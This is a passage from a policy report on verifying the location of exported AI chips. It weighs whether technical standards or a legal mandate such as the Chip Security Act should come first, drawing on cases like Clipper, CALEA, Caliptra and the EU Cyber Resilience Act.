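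Gulf buyers have accepted strict conditions in return for access to US chips. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. This suggests that conditions can make approval easier. It doesn't show how these buyers would respond to a location check, or whether they would have bought more chips without the conditions.

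South-East Asian governments and companies have a similar incentive. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipment of American AI chips in July 2025, after the US government raised concerns about diversion. The server supplier that Martin interviewed also saw Fleet Intelligence as a possible way to get approval. There is no clear public evidence from India or Europe that location checks have encouraged or discouraged a purchase.

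Nvidia's new requirement could provide better evidence. Researchers could compare orders from neoclouds outside the United States, which must use the tool, with orders from American neoclouds, which are exempt. They would have to treat Malaysia and the four other countries under November's new licence requirement separately, because slow licensing could also reduce orders from those countries. Orders from European neoclouds would be more informative.

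### Making a location check credible abroad

A foreign buyer needs to know what a location check sends, who can change it and who measures the result. Fleet Intelligence is fairly open about what it sends, because customers can read the source code of the agent that runs on their servers. But the agent sends Nvidia's cloud service much more than a location check needs. According to Nvidia, the service monitors how busy the GPUs are, their memory bandwidth and the health of the connections between them. Similar signals can help distinguish AI training from other work, so a foreign government might reasonably object to sending this data to an American company.

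A separate location check could send only the chip's identity and a signed random number. The data centre could also delay the chip's replies to limit how precisely the landmark server can locate the chip. For example, if a chip near Singapore would normally answer in 4 milliseconds and the operator holds each reply until 10 milliseconds have passed, the reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. That still excludes Hainan, which is almost 2,000 km away. But it leaves only about 3 milliseconds for unexpected network delays before the check becomes inconclusive.

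Open code for the agent doesn't show what the GPU's firmware does, and a pass from Nvidia's attestation service shows only that the chip runs what Nvidia approved. To check what the firmware does, an outside laboratory would need its source code and a way to build that code into a file with the same hash as the firmware on the chip.

Britain's experience with Huawei shows why that last step matters. From 2010, a centre in England examined Huawei's telecoms equipment, including its source code. In 2019, the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance. It found serious engineering defects, which British officials did not attribute to Chinese state interference. The centre also struggled to confirm that the code it inspected matched the code in use. Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment in 2020, after American sanctions disrupted the company's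 chip supply. Outside testing gave the British government better information but could not remove the political and supply risks.

An arrangement like Caliptra's, in which the owner signs the firmware alongside the maker, could give buyers some protection against unwanted updates. Nvidia then couldn't add a shut-off function without the owner's approval. But a smuggler could also refuse an update that fixed the location check, so an export agency would probably require a minimum firmware version.

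Buyers also have to trust whoever runs the landmark servers, because the chip's signature proves which chip answered but only the landmark's clock records how long the answer took. A dishonest operator could add 10 milliseconds to its records and make a compliant data centre look suspicious. CSET proposes an independent operator certified by BIS, which would reduce the conflict of interest at Nvidia, but a buyer in Malaysia might still see that operator as an arm of the US government.

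A Malaysian agency could run landmarks alongside the American-certified ones and share the raw timings. If one landmark measured 4 milliseconds and another in the same city measured 14, both governments would know to check the measurements before accusing the data centre.

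## Should standards come before mandates? The arguments tested on the cases

The cases differ in who wrote the technical requirements, whether a legal duty already existed, and which attackers the testers had in mind.

| Case | Who wrote the standard | Did a law come first? | Tests, and against whom | Time taken | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra and SPDM | Chip and cloud companies; DMTF | No | Outside code review and bug hunts; mainly software attackers | About 2 years to Caliptra 1.0 | Founders are adopting Caliptra; few AI chips confirmed |
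| Nvidia's confidential computing | Nvidia, partly on open protocols | No | Academic attacks; threat model excludes "sophisticated" physical ones | About 2 years from the H100's launch to general release | On sale, optional |
| FIPS 140-3 | NIST | Yes, for federal agencies | Accredited laboratories; at Level 2, tampering must leave evidence | About 29 months for the H100 | Part of the H100 certified |
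| Ping-based location checks | Nobody yet | No; bill pending | Network trials; no published test against a hostile owner | Not started | Nvidia's own tool, on over 100,000 GPUs |
| Metering, licences, FlexHEG | Nobody yet | No | Small prototypes; faulty or hacked software | 6–8 years or more (estimate) | None |
| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | BIS would set the requirements | It would | Study of attacks due after 2 years | 1 year to the duty | Not yet law |
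| Clipper chip | NSA; NIST published it | No | Cleared experts examined the cipher; an outsider beat the escrow | 10 months | At most 15,000 AT&T devices by early 1996 |
| CALEA | Industry committee; the FCC added features | Yes | Standard left out the software that controls wiretaps | Nearly 8 years, with disputes | Phone networks across the country |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | European standards bodies | Yes | Draft calls for attempted attacks, mostly by weak attackers | About 2 years from request to planned publication | Main duties start December 2027 |
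| China's "secure and reliable" lists | Two state bodies | Purchasing rules came at the same time | Evaluators also judge whether the developer can keep supplying | Lists since December 2023 | Government purchases of domestic CPUs |

Large buyers wanted to check firmware, so Caliptra and SPDM needed no law. Standards bodies started work for CALEA and the Cyber Resilience Act only after the laws had passed. None of the completed tests shows whether a well-equipped owner could make an AI chip report a false location.

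The ten cases can help test the particular claims each side makes, but they can't settle whether standards should come before mandates, because they differ in much besides whether the law or the standard came first. Many of Clipper's critics, for instance, disliked its purpose as much as its design.

### The trade associations' case for waiting

On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the Chip Security Act as it then stood. They wanted Congress to start by giving enforcement agencies more money. NIST would then lead a review of feasibility and standardisation with industry. In their view, Congress should write a technical requirement into law only as a last resort, after the feature had been standardised and proved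 secure and scalable in real conditions.

The government had taken a similar position a year earlier. In March 2024, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said someone would have to show such a technology was "workable" before BIS tried to mandate it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports* (2024).

The associations' first premise is that an untested feature may fail or create new vulnerabilities. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that chipmakers would sell the same chips in the United States, so an attacker who broke the location feature might find the chips in American military and government systems. Older chips could keep the flaw long after the rules had changed. The flaw in Clipper's escrow and the TEE.fail attack both support the premise.

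How much testing this justifies depends on the harm a failure could do. A faulty location check might miss a smuggled chip, or delay an honest operator and perhaps lose it a sale, whereas a faulty operating licence could stop chips in hospitals and power companies. The premise is therefore a strong reason to delay requiring off-switches and a weaker reason to delay requiring location checks. CAIS Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text neither requires nor forbids them.

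The second premise, that standardisation exposes faults, needs more qualification. Outside reviewers found serious flaws in Caliptra before its first full release, but they did so by examining open code. A public comment period failed to catch Clipper's checksum flaw, and NIST's location label still could not detect a moved server after three years of drafting. A review that settled only message formats would probably miss the faults that matter most for export control. The associations' proposal would be stronger if it required NIST to publish its threat model and pay outsiders to attack the result.

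The associations also warned that hasty legislation would produce fragmented and incompatible designs. China's rules on foreign encryption had that effect, leaving PC makers with two rival security chips, the TPM and the TCM, for years. But companies can produce incompatible designs without any law. Nvidia, Intel and AMD each chose their own threat model for confidential computing, and TEE.fail exploited the gap between them. A law can also encourage a common design, as CALEA did when its safe harbour gave phone companies a reason to agree on one interface. A mandate is most likely to cause fragmentation if it requires each chipmaker to comply by a short deadline without a common specification to follow.

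Standardisation wouldn't answer every objection in the letter. The associations pointed out that Chinese companies can use chips remotely, and Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and even a perfectly standardised ping would give the same result for both. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the negotiated defence bill would address remote access separately, by making the Commerce Department require a licence for it.

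The letter's test for legislation is also nearly circular. The associations wanted proof at scale rather than demonstrations in closed, controlled settings, but a feature reaches that scale only if someone has a reason to deploy it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence now partly meets the test because it runs at scale on real networks, but it has not yet been tested against hostile owners.

### Who would build the feature without a duty?

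The large buyers behind Caliptra have little reason to pay for a location check, so chipmakers have little reason to build one. Carlo Caro argues in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. By December 2026, he was telling senators that smuggling did happen.

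Current law reinforces this. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they have "knowledge" that the buyer intends to divert them. Exporters must follow up warning signs and may not deliberately avoid information. But a company that built a reliable location check would learn about many more suspicious chips, and it could have to investigate each one and perhaps lose a customer.

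Nvidia built a tool before any law required one, which seems to count against this reply. But Congress was considering the Chip Security Act at the time, so the threat of a mandate probably had some effect.

Companies that oppose a requirement can also influence how long its standard takes. DMTF's members wanted SPDM 1.4 and finished it quickly, while the committee writing the CALEA standard was divided and took nearly three years. The associations proposed no deadline for NIST's review in their letter. NIST would be more neutral than an industry committee, but it would still depend on chipmakers for technical knowledge, as it did for its guide to server hardware.

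Supporters of a mandate can have a commercial interest too. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urges Congress to pass the Act and make location verification a core part of export policy, and GeoComply sells location checks. A standards committee would therefore need rules to limit the influence of both future vendors and the companies that would have to comply.

Waiting for standards would also allow more chips to be smuggled in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the publicly alleged cases alone equal about a quarter of the computing power that China obtained legally or made itself. If most of its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents dates from 2024 and 2025, the average was about 330,000 a year. At that rate, smugglers would move between 660,000 and a million more during the two to three years that a documented NIST prototype would probably take. That range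 is an upper limit on the smuggling that acting sooner could prevent, because some smugglers would evade any check. It is also rough, because the annual figure could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

More money for enforcement, the associations' first request, could reduce that cost. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as underfunded and dependent on outdated technology. They think the $450 million the Trump administration requested for the agency for fiscal 2027 would help but not close the gap. Congress could both increase enforcement funding and pass a location requirement. More inspectors would make any location check more useful, because somebody has to visit the sites that fail it.

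### The case for legislating first

Supporters of an early mandate argue that the technology already exists. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes timing checks as cheap, feasible and familiar from years of commercial use. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites a $2.5 billion smuggling operation as evidence that current enforcement is inadequate. However, commercial use is weak evidence that timing checks would work against owners who are prepared to extract a key.

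The better argument for legislating first is that a legal duty prompts industry to write a standard. In both CALEA and the Cyber Resilience Act, the legislature set the required result, which gave industry a reason to work out the details. The duty also applied to companies that would not have volunteered. Clipper had a finished standard but no obligation to use it, and it found few customers outside the government. These cases do not show that the standards written under a mandate were good.

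A mandate could lock in a weak method. Suppose Congress had required in early 2025 that a server's confidential virtual machine attest to its GPU's location. The TEE.fail attack would have defeated that check by October, and companies would have had to keep running it until Congress changed the law. The June 2026 amendment mostly avoids this problem because it lets Commerce choose the mechanisms.

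A mandate can also lead governments to certify something that nobody knows how to test. If the rule sets no error rate, an assessor could pass a data centre that is missing half its chips because the company had installed the approved software and filed its forms.

Nuclear inspection shows how this can happen. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the International Atomic Energy Agency at first relied heavily on routine facility inspections, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to combine inspections with wider information about each country's nuclear capabilities. Chip smugglers have already exploited the same weakness. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors,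 and then shipped them to China. A yearly check made while the chips were in the data centre would have passed them.

False assurance does the most damage when officials act on it. If BIS approves larger exports because a weak check is in place, the check could increase the number of chips that smugglers can reach.

Deadlines also create a risk for the companies, as CALEA's postponed compliance date and the late standards under the Cyber Resilience Act show. So a legislature that sets a duty before the standard exists should also decide what companies may do if the standard is late.

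### Rules that leave room to learn

CSET recommends that regulators first require location verification but let each responsible company choose its method, so that industry can develop and test different approaches. After a testing period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or continue to let companies choose.

Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS should accept any method that meets CSET's four criteria. Only physical inspections and pings now meet them, so there would be few methods to choose from. The June amendment resembles this plan but is looser, because it would also accept trusted companies' own statements, which give BIS much less to verify.

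CSET would also make one entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it isn't there, even after several resales. That entity could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. This would close a large gap in the current system, where responsibility becomes harder to enforce each time a distributor or reseller passes the chip on.

A testing period produces useful evidence only if somebody tries to cheat. BIS could pay a team to move a few chips without telling the people who run the checks, relay replies through private cables, or try to copy keys. It could then publish how many attempts each method caught. In January 2024, CNAS proposed a related programme. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments would have experts attack AI chips, while flexible export licences supported a gradual introduction of the security features. Without such attacks, BIS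 might choose the method that produced the fewest complaints from honest customers.

CNAS's main alternative to a mandate is to exempt chips from new export restrictions if they have a set of security features defined by Commerce. For example, an exporter selling to Vietnam or the United Arab Emirates could expect approval if the chips had secure location verification and refusal if they did not. This incentive could be large, since an order of 10,000 chips is worth $340 million at the H100's release price. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware and the first year of landmark servers would cost at most about $13.5 million.

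BIS has already tried a version of this with its National Validated End User programme, which made authorisation for foreign data centres conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS explicitly included timing-based checks, and expects such conditions to start a "race to the top" among chipmakers. But the programme was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce withdrew in May 2025 before most of it took effect, so it produced little evidence.

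That withdrawal also shows the weakness of the approach. Easier licences are valuable only while ordinary licences are hard to get. A chipmaker deciding in 2024 whether to spend years on a better-protected key would have had to guess what US export policy would be when the chip came out. Since then, the government has both tightened and loosened its controls. BIS's November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries has made the incentive stronger again. The incentive would be more reliable if Commerce promised that a feature approved today would keep its benefits for the life of the chip, unless someone broke the feature.

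Advance market commitments would pay for development more directly. The buyer promises to purchase a certain quantity of a product that doesn't exist yet, provided it meets a published specification. Donors used such a commitment to encourage the supply of pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. The US government's promise to buy Clipper devices persuaded AT&T to change its product but did not create other customers. For AI chips, a commitment might work best for parts that manufacturers could also sell to other customers, such as tamper-resistant enclosures that protect model weights. Ordinary federal purchasing could also spread the use of protected keys and attestation, but not location checks.

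A safe harbour could follow once one of these approaches had produced a tested method. But companies could then keep their protection even after researchers had broken the standard. CALEA's procedure for challenging a deficient standard led to more than four years of dispute. BIS would need the power to suspend the safe harbour quickly, at least for new exports. Companies would have a short period to fix chips already abroad.

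These designs fit together fairly well. Companies can start choosing their own methods immediately, easier licences can reward those that exceed the minimum, and the safe harbour can wait for the test results. They all depend on BIS having enough engineers to judge those results. The budget office estimates ten extra staff for the whole Act, so few would be available for this work.

### What existing law says about standards

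American law already generally favors voluntary standards. Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies must use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses its own standard instead has to explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, gives detailed instructions for both regulation and purchasing. NIST, for example, based its security rules for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790.

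Neither the 1995 act nor the circular requires an agency to wait for a standard. If BIS wanted exported chips to prove their identity, it would have to consider SPDM and explain any decision to reject it. If BIS wanted them to prove their location, no consensus standard exists, so it could write its own requirement. The circular also lets agencies decide how much protection the public needs, so BIS could adopt SPDM's messages and still require stronger protection for the key than any industry standard does.

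The circular also requires a consensus body's process to be open, balance different interests, follow fair procedures, allow appeals and aim for general agreement. A regulator might hesitate to treat Caliptra's public specification as a consensus standard because, although anyone can contribute, four companies control its major decisions. Only companies could take part in the final vote on CALEA's interim standard, which would raise the same doubt about balance.

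International trade law contains a similar preference. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base compulsory product rules on relevant international standards where these exist or are nearly complete. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, which can include national security. ISO and IEC adopted SPDM in February 2026, so a country that made chip attestation compulsory for products on its market would normally have to start from SPDM or justify using something else. No international standard exists for location checks. It is unclear how far the agreement covers rules on a country's own exports, such as the Chip Security Act.

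The WTO's main treaty on goods has a broader security exception. It lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that panels may review whether those circumstances exist. The United States maintains that each country judges this for itself, including when it responded to China's December 2022 complaint about US chip export controls. Trade law is therefore unlikely to force the United States to wait for a standard. It could matter more to a country that wanted location checks on imported chips and had no comparable security argument.
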